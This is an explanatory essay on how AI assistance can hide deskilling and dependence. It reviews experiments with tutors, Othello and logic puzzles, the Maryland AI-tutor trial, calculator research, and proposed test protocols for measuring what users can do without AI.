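Longer exposure to AI was not associated with a greater loss in performance. The Polish doctors had the least exposure and the worst result, while support agents gained more the longer they used their assistant. This is some evidence that skills do not decline steadily with AI use, though the jobs are too different for a firm conclusion. It might also take years of exposure for doctors to lose a skill they have practised for decades.

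What the tool shows its users may matter more. A suggested reply is a complete example of how to handle a problem, and the agent can reuse it when another customer has the same problem. The people who learned to write better cover letters from an AI tool also had finished examples to imitate. A mark on the screen shows a doctor where one polyp is, but it does not teach the doctor how to search for polyps in the next patient. The less experienced Norwegian doctors fit this explanation, since they found more polyps with the software but showed no clear lasting gain without it.

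Many of the support agents were also still learning their job, while the Polish doctors had mastered theirs long ago. The highly skilled agents were most like those doctors because they had little to learn from the assistant's suggestions. Their results during outages would be a better guide to deskilling among experts than the average for all agents.

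## How can assisted scores hide dependence and deskilling?

When an AI tool completes most of the tasks, the user's score with it depends mainly on how good the tool is. The user's own skill affects only the tasks the tool fails, so skill can fall a lot while the score barely changes. If the tool improves in the meantime, the score can even rise.

### A simple model of an assisted score

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A tool solves a share r of someone's tasks, and she solves what she can of the rest by herself. Her skill, s, is the share of tasks she can solve without help. Her assisted score is then

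A = r + (1 − r)s

and her unassisted score is s.

Suppose the tool solves 90% of tasks and she can solve 70% alone. She solves 70% of the tasks the tool fails, so A is 0.97. If her skill falls by 20 points to 0.5, A falls by only 2 points to 0.95, because the formula multiplies s by 1 − r, which is 0.1 here. If a new version of the tool then solves 95% of tasks, A rises to 0.975, higher than before she lost any skill.

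| Situation | Tool's share (r) | Skill (s) | Assisted score (A) | Apparent benefit (A − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.970 | 0.270 |
| Skill falls | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.450 |
| Skill falls and the tool improves | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.975 | 0.475 |

The last column shows the difference an employer would find in her results by switching the tool off for a day. The tool is the same in the first two rows, but its apparent benefit grows from 27 points to 45 because she has become worse at working alone. Budzyń and colleagues raised this concern about trials of colonoscopy software. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) mentions concurrent work arguing that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity for a similar reason.

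A 2-point drop is also hard to distinguish from random variation. By a standard calculation, an employer would need about 1,500 tasks from each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 95%, but only about 90 from each to detect the fall from 70% to 50% in her work without the tool.

Her loss becomes easier to see when the tool can do less. If her work changes and the tool solves only 60% of the new tasks, she scores 80% instead of the 88% she would have scored with her old skill. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) similarly predicts that the effect of handing work to AI may stay partly hidden until the tasks change. It assumes that people learn much less from a task when AI helps, and that repeated reliance can also wear down skill they already have.

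Another model, in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), adds a feedback loop in which people whose competence falls below a threshold are more tempted to hand work over, so they practise less and lose more competence. Under some conditions, their performance with the tool stays high while their competence without it collapses. The paper argues that researchers have already observed this divergence. But two of the findings it cites, weaker brain connectivity in people writing with a language model and lower self-reported critical thinking among AI users, don't measure how well people perform without AI.

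### When users miss the tool's mistakes

The formula assumes that users notice every time the tool fails and then do the task themselves. It also assumes that these tasks are no harder for them than the others, and that they never replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

If the user notices only a share d of the failures, her score becomes

A = r + (1 − r)ds.

When d is one half, the same loss of skill lowers A from 0.935 to 0.925. Her score is lower than before, but it is now an even weaker measure of her skill. If she accepts everything the tool produces, A equals r and contains no information about her skill.

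Noticing a mistake often takes skill too. If her chance of noticing one equals s, the formula becomes A = r + (1 − r)s², and her score falls from 0.949 to 0.925. This drop of 2.4 points is slightly larger than the 2 points in the original model, but still small next to the 20 points of skill she lost.

The Turkish experiment suggests that people can miss many of an AI's mistakes. GPT Base gave correct answers 51% of the time, and the control group earned 28% of the marks in practice. If students had caught every wrong answer and then done as well as the control group on those problems, the formula predicts a score of about 65%. They scored 42%. This comparison is crude because students did not necessarily ask about every problem, and GPT-4 tended to fail on the harder ones. Still, a shortfall of 23 points would be surprising if they had caught most of the mistakes. Bastani and colleagues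 conclude that students either could not detect the errors or were unwilling to make the effort to check.

The simple formula also leaves out how hard people try. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, output depends on the user's effort plus a contribution from skill and AI, and users choose their effort by weighing better output against the burden of working harder. Suppose someone finds it worth working until the total reaches 10 units. Her skill supplies 6, so she adds 4 of effort. If a tool then supplies 3, she needs only 1 unit of effort to reach the same total. Her output is unchanged, so her manager notices nothing, but she builds less skill because skill comes from effort in this model.

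Aouad and colleagues prove that more AI assistance can lower even assisted output in the long run, if the loss of skill outweighs the direct help. They also show that improving how well a tool performs when it works, without making it fail less often, can reduce average output. Users put in less effort with the better tool, so they produce less when it fails.

### Predicting solo performance from assisted performance

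*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) compared how people solved logic puzzles with AI and afterwards without it. The 124 participants, all US adults with university degrees, used five clues to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes during which two of the three groups could request help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. The AI was simulated and always right, so bad advice cannot explain the results.

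A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other, or about 1.5 and 2.7 cents of bonus pay. Assigning these prices at random let the researchers encourage one group to use more help than the other while leaving the decision to each participant. People made an average of 6.7 requests at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher one, although chance could explain this difference.

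The researchers measured performance as the number of objects placed correctly per minute. They used a single regression for all participants to predict each person's final rate from their rate in the middle period. People who had requested help finished 0.22 objects per minute below their predicted rate, and everyone else finished 0.15 above.

The errors in such a regression average zero across everyone, so if one group does worse than predicted, the other must do better. These two errors therefore amount to one finding, a gap of about 0.37 between the groups. If two people were equally fast in the middle period, the one who had used AI was typically about a tenth slower when both worked alone, so judging them by that period would have overrated the AI user.

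AI use may not have caused the gap, because participants chose whether to ask for help. Of the 82 who could, 33 never did, and those who did may already have been slower learners. The randomised comparison also weakly suggests that access to AI slowed improvement. From the first period to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32, but even the largest of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest result is that people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle at the end, compared with 92 for those who had no AI. They were just as accurate, so any loss was in speed.

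Wu and colleagues also wanted to know which habits went with learning. Accuracy and speed are both imperfect signs of ability, so they used a statistical model to estimate an underlying, or latent, ability from the two together. In simplified form, it is

final ability = initial ability + change

change = a + b × initial ability + c × solo share + chance.

Solo share is the fraction of time someone spent on a puzzle before first requesting help, averaged over the middle period. A person who never asked for help has a solo share of 1. People who worked longer before asking tended to improve more. One extra minute of solo work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end.

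When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, they found no relationship with improvement. A company that only counted requests would have learned nothing about who was improving less, though the timing of the requests gave some indication.

This evidence is weak. The 95% interval for c runs from 0.002 to 0.246, and it includes zero once the model also accounts for the price of help. Since 75 of the 124 participants never asked for help, solo share also partly reflects whether people used AI at all.

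### High scores with help and low scores alone

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found that assisted scores can also rank people in the wrong order. The study used the board game Othello, in which the winner is the player with more of the 64 discs at the end. In the study, 111 adults played out the end of a game with a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while another 100 played it without AI. A solver gave the assistant the best next move, which it would reveal on request. Everyone then played two related endgames alone.

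People with the assistant finished the first game with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without it. In the later games, the former AI users had only 0.25 more discs than the others, with a 95% interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. The help produced no reliable gain once it ended, but no clear loss either.

Within the AI group, however, people who did better with help tended to do worse alone. The correlation was −0.307 among the 97 people who finished every game, which is a moderate relationship on a scale from −1 to 1, with many exceptions. Li and colleagues also divided these people into those who did well and those who did badly. The cut-off was half the discs for the assisted game and the group's median for the later games. Of the 29 who did well with help, 11 (38%) also did well alone, compared with 45 (66%) of the 68 who did badly with help.

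In the simple model, a less skilled person can outscore a more skilled one by handing more work to the tool. If the tool did the same share of everyone's work, more skill would always mean a higher score. Suppose one person has a skill of 0.5 and lets the tool solve 95% of her tasks, while another has a skill of 0.7 and lets it solve half. With the tool, the first scores 0.975 and the second scores 0.85.

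The players' messages fit this explanation. Players who more often asked outright for the next move scored higher with the assistant (a correlation of 0.375) and lower without it (−0.222). Those who more often explained their own thinking scored no higher with the assistant but scored higher without it (0.358).

Two extreme cases show the difference. One player opened with "where?!", typed "now?" four times, and won the assisted game with 33 discs after a 68-second conversation. That player averaged 24 discs alone. Another asked about general principles, such as whether to favour edge squares, but never asked for a move, and lost the assisted game badly with 19 discs. This player averaged 36 discs alone, tied for the highest score in the study.

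These associations may not be causal, because people who pay close attention to the board may both talk more about their reasoning and learn more. The researchers adjusted for earlier signs of skill, but those signs barely predicted later scores even among people without AI. The assisted game was also harder than the later ones. Estimating how much of the negative correlation is due to AI would require comparing it with the correlation between the same games among people who played all of them without AI.

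### Smaller differences between students

If a tool solves most tasks for everyone, it also makes people's scores more alike. In the simple model, two students with skills of 0.3 and 0.8 score 0.93 and 0.98 with a tool that solves 90% of tasks. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, although neither has learned anything.

Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in Turkey. During practice sessions, GPT Base raised scores by about 18 points for students with below-median previous grades and about 10 points for the others. In the exam, both halves scored lower than the control group by similar amounts, so GPT Base did not help the weaker students catch up.

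The researchers measured how evenly marks were spread within each class using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each student's share of the class's total marks. A lower index means a more even spread. Both GPT Base and GPT Tutor lowered the index during practice, but neither had a clear effect on it in the exam.

The narrowing during practice comes partly from how the index is calculated. If two students score 20 and 40 and a tool adds 30 points to each, their scores become 50 and 70. The gap is still 20 points, but the index falls from 0.56 to 0.51 because the scores are more equal as shares of the total. GPT Base's larger benefit for weaker students is better evidence that differences really shrank.

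A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have had more trouble telling which students needed help. Similarly, when AI brings new employees' performance closer to that of experienced ones, as it did in customer support, their scores with AI cannot show whether they have learned the job.

### Usage, speed and satisfaction

Developers often judge a product by how much people use it and whether they keep coming back (retention). Both can rise as users become dependent. Suppose the user in the simple model tries every task alone first and asks for help only when she fails. If her skill falls from 0.7 to 0.5, she will ask for help with 50% of her tasks instead of 30%. Giving up the tool would also lower her score by 45 points instead of 27, so she has more reason to keep paying for it.

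Heavy use is not a reliable sign of dependence. In Turkey, students exchanged fewer messages with GPT Base, the more harmful tutor, than with the less harmful one, probably because GPT Base gave them the solutions. A developer trying to maximise messages would have chosen the less harmful tutor, but for a reason unrelated to learning.

In a related experiment with 139 people playing Connect Four, Li and colleagues did find that those who used generative AI more than a few times a week were more likely to do badly alone. This result was exploratory, and it could also be because people who find such problems difficult turn to AI more often.

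A shorter completion time also does not show whether people have learned something or are relying on AI. The students in the Chinese county finished their homework faster while their exam scores fell. Rismanchian, who led the study that found US students speeding through word problems, told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in "writing, science, everything", but the study covered only mathematics and was released as a working paper without peer review. The customer-support agents, by contrast, apparently became faster because they learned.

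People's opinions are a poor substitute for a test, as the Turkish students showed when they misjudged how much they had learned. In the Othello study, the players who later did better alone had rated the assistant less easy to use (an average of 4.03 out of 5, against 4.39 from the others) and had felt less successful while using it (2.72 out of 7, against 3.66). The player who lost the assisted game but averaged 36 discs alone called the assistant's advice "not helpful" because it kept telling them to think about the opponent's options.

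The researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, and ease-of-use ratings did not clearly differ in the Connect Four experiment. Even so, a plausible explanation for the pattern is that a player who works through a hard position is more aware of its difficulty than one who is given the right move.

Experienced workers may be no better at judging themselves. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) points out that professionals may not know how much their skills have declined, and often play down any decline they notice. Its researchers therefore asked about efforts to maintain skills instead of asking directly about lost skill. This avoids part of the problem but still measures what people report doing, not how well they can work without AI.

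### Comparing two assistants

Companies often test a new version of a product by randomly assigning some users to it and comparing them with users of the old version. Suppose the old assistant solves 90% of tasks, and its users can solve 70% on their own. The new one solves 95%, but its users' unassisted success rate falls to 50%. If users attempt the tasks the assistant fails, the assisted scores are 97% for the old version and 97.5% for the new one, so the company would release the new version. Usage and retention might support the same decision. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the company would miss the difference in skill unless it also tested users without the assistant.

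Testing both groups without AI would reveal this loss, but not a loss that both assistants cause equally. If both lower skill from 0.7 to 0.5, their users will do equally well in a test without AI, and the company may conclude that neither is harmful. To detect the shared loss, the company would also need a control group that never had an assistant, or at least scores from before people began to use one.

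Even with a control group, a company can miss dependence and deskilling if it measures everyone only during practice. In the Turkish experiment, the GPT Base group would have looked better off than the group without AI if judged on practice scores alone.

### Harmful dependence and ordinary reliance

Relying on a tool means using it routinely, and many people do so without harm. An accountant may use a spreadsheet every day and still be able to check a total by hand. Another accountant may have become so slow at arithmetic that she depends on the spreadsheet, but this matters little if she always has one and can tell when a result looks wrong.

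Dependence is harmful when people need a skill they have lost or never gained. Sometimes the skill is itself the goal, as in surgical training, rehabilitation and high-performance driving (*Proximal State Nudging*, 2026). People also need skill to check a tool's work, or to take over when the tool is unavailable.

The simple model can show how often a tool must be unavailable before the loss outweighs the benefit. If a user has the tool for a share v of her tasks, her overall score is

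vA + (1 − v)s.

In the earlier example, the user's skill fell from 0.7 to 0.5 while the tool improved from 0.90 to 0.95. If she has to do 1% of her tasks without the tool, her overall score rises slightly, from 96.7% to 97.0%. At 5%, it falls from 95.7% to 95.1%. The break-even point is about one task in 40.

This calculation treats all tasks as equally important. If the tool tends to be unavailable in emergencies, the harm from even rare failures could outweigh the everyday gain. A user might reasonably accept that risk, but she needs to know s to weigh it, and she cannot work out s from a score of 97.5% with the tool.

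## What can make an unassisted test misleading?

A score without AI depends on skill, but also on when people take the test, how closely the problems resemble the ones they practised, whether they knew they would lose the AI, and how hard they try. The difference between the AI group and a control group also depends on what the control group did instead and who dropped out before the test. Any of these factors can create or hide a gap between the groups.

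### Lessons from practice with feedback

Researchers studying how people learn movements met this problem when trying to work out how often a coach should give feedback. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter (1984), in *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*, reviewed experiments in which people practised a movement and then heard how far off they had been. Frequent feedback tended to improve performance during practice, but people who had received it often did worse in later tests without it.

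The review's explanation is the guidance hypothesis. Feedback steers learners towards the right movement, but those who get it after every attempt can come to rely on it. They pay less attention to how the movement feels, so they can't correct themselves once the feedback stops. In *Summary Knowledge of Results for Skill Acquisition* (Schmidt, Young and colleagues, 1989), people who learned their error after every attempt did better in practice than those who waited for a summary of up to 15 attempts, but worse two days later without feedback. The hypothesis does not hold for every skill. In *Frequent Feedback Enhances Complex Motor Skill Learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998), frequent feedback improved learning on a ski simulator.

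Salmoni and colleagues argued that researchers should test all groups under the same conditions. If some people still have feedback during the test and others don't, the scores mix what people learned from earlier feedback with how much feedback is helping them during the test. When the conditions are the same, only the earlier practice can explain a difference between groups. Waiting a day or more before the test also lets tiredness, boredom and other temporary effects of practice wear off.

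People who practised with AI lose it just before an unassisted test, and the change itself may lower their scores, while people who practised alone take the test under the conditions they are used to. For this reason, the control group in the second fraction experiment had a sidebar that also disappeared before the final problems.

### When to test and which problems to use

A test given immediately after people use a chatbot can overstate or understate what they can do without it. They may score better than they would a week later because they still remember the chatbot's solution, or worse because they are irritated at losing access to it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, with later tests for tools that people will use for months.

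If researchers test people both immediately and a week later, the first test gives everyone some unassisted practice, which might help the AI group catch up by the second. Researchers can avoid this by randomly choosing some people from each group to skip the first test.

An unassisted test can mislead through its choice of problems as well as its timing. Oreopoulos and colleagues studied mathematics practice in which students aimed for three correct answers in a row. Setting this goal led more students to reach three in a row but did not by itself improve their scores on a delayed test. Delayed scores were most encouraging when the goal was combined with AI help, but the gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on an exercise the students had practised. A test limited to that exercise would have suggested a broader benefit than the students received.

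New problems can differ a little or a lot from the ones people practised. Suppose someone has practised checking a false claim about a vaccine. Another vaccine claim that rests on similar evidence would be an easy test of transfer. A health claim that calls for a different kind of evidence would be harder, and a claim about climate policy would be harder still. If researchers use only distant problems, they may find no difference between two methods because the benefits of neither carry over that far.

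### Surprise and low effort

The results of an unassisted test can depend on whether people know it is coming. Taking AI away without warning shows how they cope with an outage. Telling them a week ahead shows what they can do after preparing, though they may use the AI differently in the meantime. Both tests are useful. The Turkish students must have expected an exam without AI by their second session, yet those with GPT Base hardly changed what they asked it, so surprise is unlikely to explain most of the drop in their exam scores.

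EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* describes an experiment in which Brazilian middle-school students did two creative tasks. Students who had AI for the first task lost their advantage when the researchers withdrew it for the second, and those who had relied on it most did worse than students who never had it. The heaviest users may have missed useful practice, but they may also have been discouraged by having to do slowly what had just been quick, or have been less keen on such tasks to begin with.

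A person who can add fractions but gives up after ten seconds gets the same mark as one who can't add them. Excluding skipped problems gives some idea of how much this matters. In the second fraction experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the final problems they attempted and the control group about 83%, a gap of 4 points, compared with 6 when skipped problems are included. But people tend to skip problems they find hard, so excluding them can also hide missing skill.

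A better approach is to pay a randomly chosen half of each group for correct answers. Suppose the AI group scores 60% without pay and 68% with it, while the control group scores 70% and 71%. The gap falls from 10 points to 3, which suggests that low effort caused most of the original gap. The fraction experiments did not pay for correct answers, so nobody knows whether pay would have narrowed their gap. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with economics textbooks that did reward exam performance, and students with the AI tutor still did better on average.

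Paying people doesn't always make a test more accurate, because a paid test shows what they can do rather than what they normally do. A nurse who can check a dose by hand but no longer bothers to will look safer on a paid test than she is.

### The comparison group and drop-out

On an unassisted test, the same AI lesson can look harmful if the comparison group spent the hour solving problems, and useful if that group spent it doing nothing. The cover-letter experiment accounted for this by including both kinds of comparison.

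Sometimes the control group also uses AI. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial in which 193 teachers in Turkey either received a customised AI assistant or taught as usual. Average student achievement did not differ between the groups, but teachers in the second group could still use any other AI tool, so the result is weak evidence of how teaching with AI compares with teaching without it.

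Drop-out can create a difference in test scores even when AI has no effect. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom would score 80 on the test and half 40, so both groups would average 60. If 20 of the weaker people in the AI group drop out, its average rises to 65. If 20 of the stronger people in the control group drop out, its average falls to 55. The AI group is now 10 points ahead, although both groups lost the same number of people. Excluding people after the experiment begins can have the same effect, and probably did in the first fraction experiment.

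Trattner therefore recommends that even studies with similar drop-out rates across groups report how many people started and finished in each group, their earlier scores, and how the result would change under different assumptions about the missing people.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

A trial at the University of Maryland shows how several of these problems can combine. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would have an AI tutor on their course site. The tutor was based on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

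Final grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower in courses with the tutor, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among sections of exactly the same course, the difference was 0.37 standard deviations and was significant. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, the losses were 2.88 and 4.12 points on a 100-point scale.

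Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, writes that the tutor "backfired with college students". Yet only about 15% of the students who had access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Low use is a common problem, and Stanford's SCALE Initiative's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* notes that many students don't engage with AI tutors. It makes the Maryland result hard to explain, though. If the tutor affected only the students who used it, then

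effect per user = average effect ÷ share who used it = −2.88 ÷ 0.146 ≈ −20 points.

An average user would have had to lose 20 points out of 100, or about two standard deviations. GPT Base lowered the Turkish students' scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation, even though they used it throughout their practice. The implied loss is even less plausible for participation in online course activities, which fell by 0.90 standard deviations among sections of the same course. With a similar share of users, each user's participation would have had to fall by about six standard deviations.

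Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that students used the tutor too little for it to have a measurable effect, and that one could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason alone. If the findings are real, he points out, being assigned the tutor must have affected students in some way other than through use. He also objects to calling it tutoring. The default setting gave direct answers, and only two instructors ended the term with the setting that guided students towards answers instead. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on a student's own work.

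The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who is also an author of the study, suggests one such route in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). She says that providing the tutor may have signalled that AI was acceptable, which prompted students to use other chatbots. This could affect people who never opened the tutor. But more use of other chatbots would probably have raised some of the Maryland grades, and the estimates for homework were zero or negative. Students with ordinary chatbots in Turkey and China got higher marks for practice or homework. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades and the effect points to outsourced work* describes research by Chirikov that links AI to higher grades in courses with a lot of writing and coding, with no change for oral presentations.

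Differences between instructors are another possible explanation. The students did not all take the same exam, and a course grade depends on what the instructor sets and how strictly he marks it. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers can affect the results, and margins of error are less reliable. Instructors also decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online. Playtech reports no significant difference in the share of assignments students handed in or in how punctual they were. That would be odd if students had become much less engaged, but it would make more sense if some instructors had set fewer online activities.

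Students in both groups of the Maryland trial could use ChatGPT or Gemini for coursework, so their grades were not a clean measure of unassisted performance either. The trial gives reason to doubt that adding a chatbot to a course site will raise grades, but it is only weak evidence that using the chatbot lowers them.

An economics course at the University of Massachusetts avoided some of these problems. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, Rojas describes teaching two sections with the same assignments and exams but allowing AI in only one. The exams were on paper, without notes or technology, according to UMass Amherst. But with only one section of each kind, any other difference between the classes could look like an effect of AI. A stronger trial would have many instructors each teach both kinds of section and give all their students the same supervised exam.

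### A protocol for testing fact-checking tools

Trattner proposes a test that deals with many of these choices in advance. It evaluates AI tools that help people judge whether online claims are true. All participants first judge some claims without AI, and then they are randomly assigned to different kinds of practice.

| Practice condition | What people do |
|---|---|
| Answer first | See the AI's verdict and explanation, then judge the claim |
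| Evidence first | See evidence and judge the claim, then see the same verdict and explanation |
| Active practice | Check similar claims without AI |
| No additional practice | Spend the same amount of time on something unrelated |

One or two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI. They may have web search or other resources, but the rules must be the same for all groups. The main result is the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE), which in simplified form is

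ETE = average later accuracy after AI practice − average later accuracy after a comparison activity.

This is an unassisted effect measured after a delay and on new material. Trattner adds a second quantity, Tool-Removal Cost (TRC), which researchers measure soon after practice by switching the AI on for some new claims and off for others, at random:

TRC = average accuracy with the AI on − average accuracy with it off.

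TRC does not measure lost skill, despite its name, because a very good tool can also make it large. Trattner therefore wants researchers to report both averages as well as the difference.

In Trattner's invented example, people later judge 70% of claims correctly after AI practice, 70% after active practice and 60% after no additional practice. The TRC is 20 points. The ETE is zero compared with active practice, which he calls "verification on loan" because the tool's present benefit does not turn into a later advantage. But the ETE is +10 points compared with no additional practice, so people did learn something from the AI. A study with only one of these comparison groups would find only one of these two results.

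Trattner also warns against treating a result that is not statistically significant as proof of no effect. Researchers should decide beforehand the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and claim equality only if the whole margin of error falls within that limit. If the limit were 3 points, the Norwegian trial of colonoscopy software could not rule out an important fall for experienced doctors, since a fall of more than 4 points remained plausible.

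The protocol is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it sorts tools correctly. It would also be expensive, because each comparison needs many people and many different claims. Even a successful trial would show only which version of the tool taught more, not why. If people learned more from the evidence-first version, the reason could be the extra effort, the order of the information or something else.

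### Working with an AI that is sometimes wrong

Many people will keep their AI system but have to deal with its mistakes. A test without AI doesn't measure how well they do this, and neither does a test with an AI that is always right. Two analysts who are equally good at their work could get the same scores on both tests, even if one accepts every answer from the AI and the other checks them.

| Analyst | Alone | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
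|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Checks answers | 70% | 100% | 60% |

The two analysts' scores differ only when the AI's advice is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they will score 90% and 96% overall. If it is right 99% of the time, they will score 99% and 99.6%, so an overall average is a poor way to find out who notices mistakes. Researchers need to report scores with correct and wrong advice separately, and they need both because an analyst who ignored the AI would score 70% whether the advice was correct or wrong, losing the benefit of its correct answers.

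The AI help in the second fraction experiment and the logic-puzzle experiment was designed to be correct, so neither could test this ability. GPT Base did make mistakes, but mostly on harder problems, where students would have done badly anyway. Trattner recommends varying whether the advice is correct independently of task difficulty, and using tasks where a mistake does no harm.

If researchers plant mistakes in half the advice, people will soon become more suspicious than they would be at work. At a rate of 2%, though, it takes about 1,000 tasks to produce 20 mistakes. Invented mistakes may also be easier to spot than a model's real ones, so it is better to collect real mistakes and spread them across easy and hard tasks.

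Flying presents the same problem, since pilots have to supervise an automatic system and take over when it fails. According to The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024), Bastani and colleagues compared the students' reliance on ChatGPT with pilots' overreliance on autopilot. That overreliance led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use autopilot less.

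Two studies that Trattner summarises suggest why fact-checking tools need this kind of test. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that imperfect guidance from a language model could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they were using it. Rani and colleagues (2026) followed people who discussed claims with an AI over four weeks. Their judgments improved while they had the AI's help. However, their accuracy before they got help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims straight after using the AI declined from week to week. The study had no group that never used AI, so the researchers could not tell whether the AI caused the decline or people had grown tired of the task.

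## Should a reward for user benefit measure performance with AI or without it?

Assisted performance is the better guide when someone needs a result and has no use for the skill behind it, and unassisted performance when someone is practising. Averaging the two according to how often AI is available gives a misleading answer with the Turkish results. Anthropic and OpenAI instead ask their models to consider what the user wants in the long run. That works well in clear cases, but someone still has to decide when a user's wishes conflict with their interests.

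### The case for measuring performance with AI

The simplest argument for the assisted measure is that people will usually have AI when they need it. Mathematics teachers once warned pupils that they wouldn't always have a calculator with them, but most people now carry one on their phone. If a bookkeeper will handle every future invoice with AI, her score without it measures her performance in a situation that may never arise.

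However, she may not keep the same AI. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That month it also accidentally reduced how long another model thinks on its "Extended" setting, and took about three and a half weeks to restore the setting. Newer models are usually better, so many of these changes probably help users. But someone who can't judge the answers can't easily tell when they have got worse.

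Many users also want a result without learning the skill. A person who hires an electrician doesn't judge the work by whether he could now rewire the house himself, but using an unassisted test would mean judging an AI system's work by that standard.

A philosophical argument questions whether the person without the tool is the right thing to test. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is a bit like testing Inga after an injury has impaired her memory.

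Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting an object as part of the mind. Otto's notebook meets them because he always has it, finds entries easily and trusts them automatically. He also wrote the entries down because he had already accepted them as true, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this was necessary. A chatbot on a phone is nearly always there and easy to consult. But trusting it automatically is risky, as GPT Base's many wrong answers show, and much of what it writes is new to the user rather than something they had already accepted.

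Clark (2025) returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, arguing that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, so using AI this way is not unnatural. He also thinks people will need to get better at judging when to trust these tools. A high score with a reliable tool does not show whether a person has this skill.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, their argument does not settle which measure to use. Otto could lose the notebook, so his family could accept the argument and still want to know how he would get home without it.

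### What happened with calculators

Schools faced a similar choice when cheap calculators arrived in the 1970s. Supporters hoped pupils would spend less time on long division and more on solving problems, while critics feared they would never learn arithmetic. The College Board added a no-calculator section to the SAT, a US university entrance test, in 2016 and dropped it when the test moved to computers.

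Two reviews of research on calculators in schools separated tests taken with calculators from tests taken without them. The first, *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986), combined 79 studies. Pupils scored much higher when they could use a calculator in the test. Average pupils who had used calculators alongside traditional lessons also tended to have better paper-and-pencil skills than those who had not. The exception was grade 4 (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to hold back basic skills.

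*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (Ellington, 2003) combined 54 studies. Pupils' skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered pupils' skills. She called for more research on whether pupils kept their skills after the lessons ended.

On the whole, calculators raised assisted performance without lowering unassisted performance. This is a good reason not to assume that every tool that does some of the work will weaken its users. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a calculator leaves more of the problem to the pupil. If a question asks how many 48-seat buses 310 people need, a pupil with a calculator still has to decide to divide 310 by 48 and then to round 6.46 up to 7, while a chatbot can do all of this from the question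 alone.

The grade 4 result may have the same explanation. Children of that age spend much of their time practising the operations a calculator performs, so using a calculator could replace practice they needed. But with so many grades and skills to compare, one bad result might also be due to chance. The pupils in these studies mostly used calculators as part of teaching, whereas the students in the Chinese county chose for themselves how to use chatbots for homework.

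### The case for measuring performance without AI

Liu and colleagues argue that AI should behave more like a good mentor. They imagine a student who brings a mentor one coding problem after another. At first the mentor explains each solution, but then she realises that the student is learning to rely on her instead of learning to code, so she stops explaining and talks to him about practice. They say current AI systems almost never decline to help in this way. They want developers to keep optimising what people can do with AI, but also to optimise what they can do without it.

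The mentor is a good model for an AI tutor because her student came to her to learn, but she is a poor model for much other work. Someone who brings an accountant a box of receipts would be annoyed to get a bookkeeping lesson, even if it made him more independent.

A more general argument is that tools fail, and people then have to manage without them. In the earlier invented example, the user's loss of skill outweighed the gain from a better tool once she had to do more than about one task in 40 without it.

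People also need skill to check a tool's work, which is a good reason to care about what users know. But a test in which the AI is sometimes wrong measures that skill better than a test without AI does.

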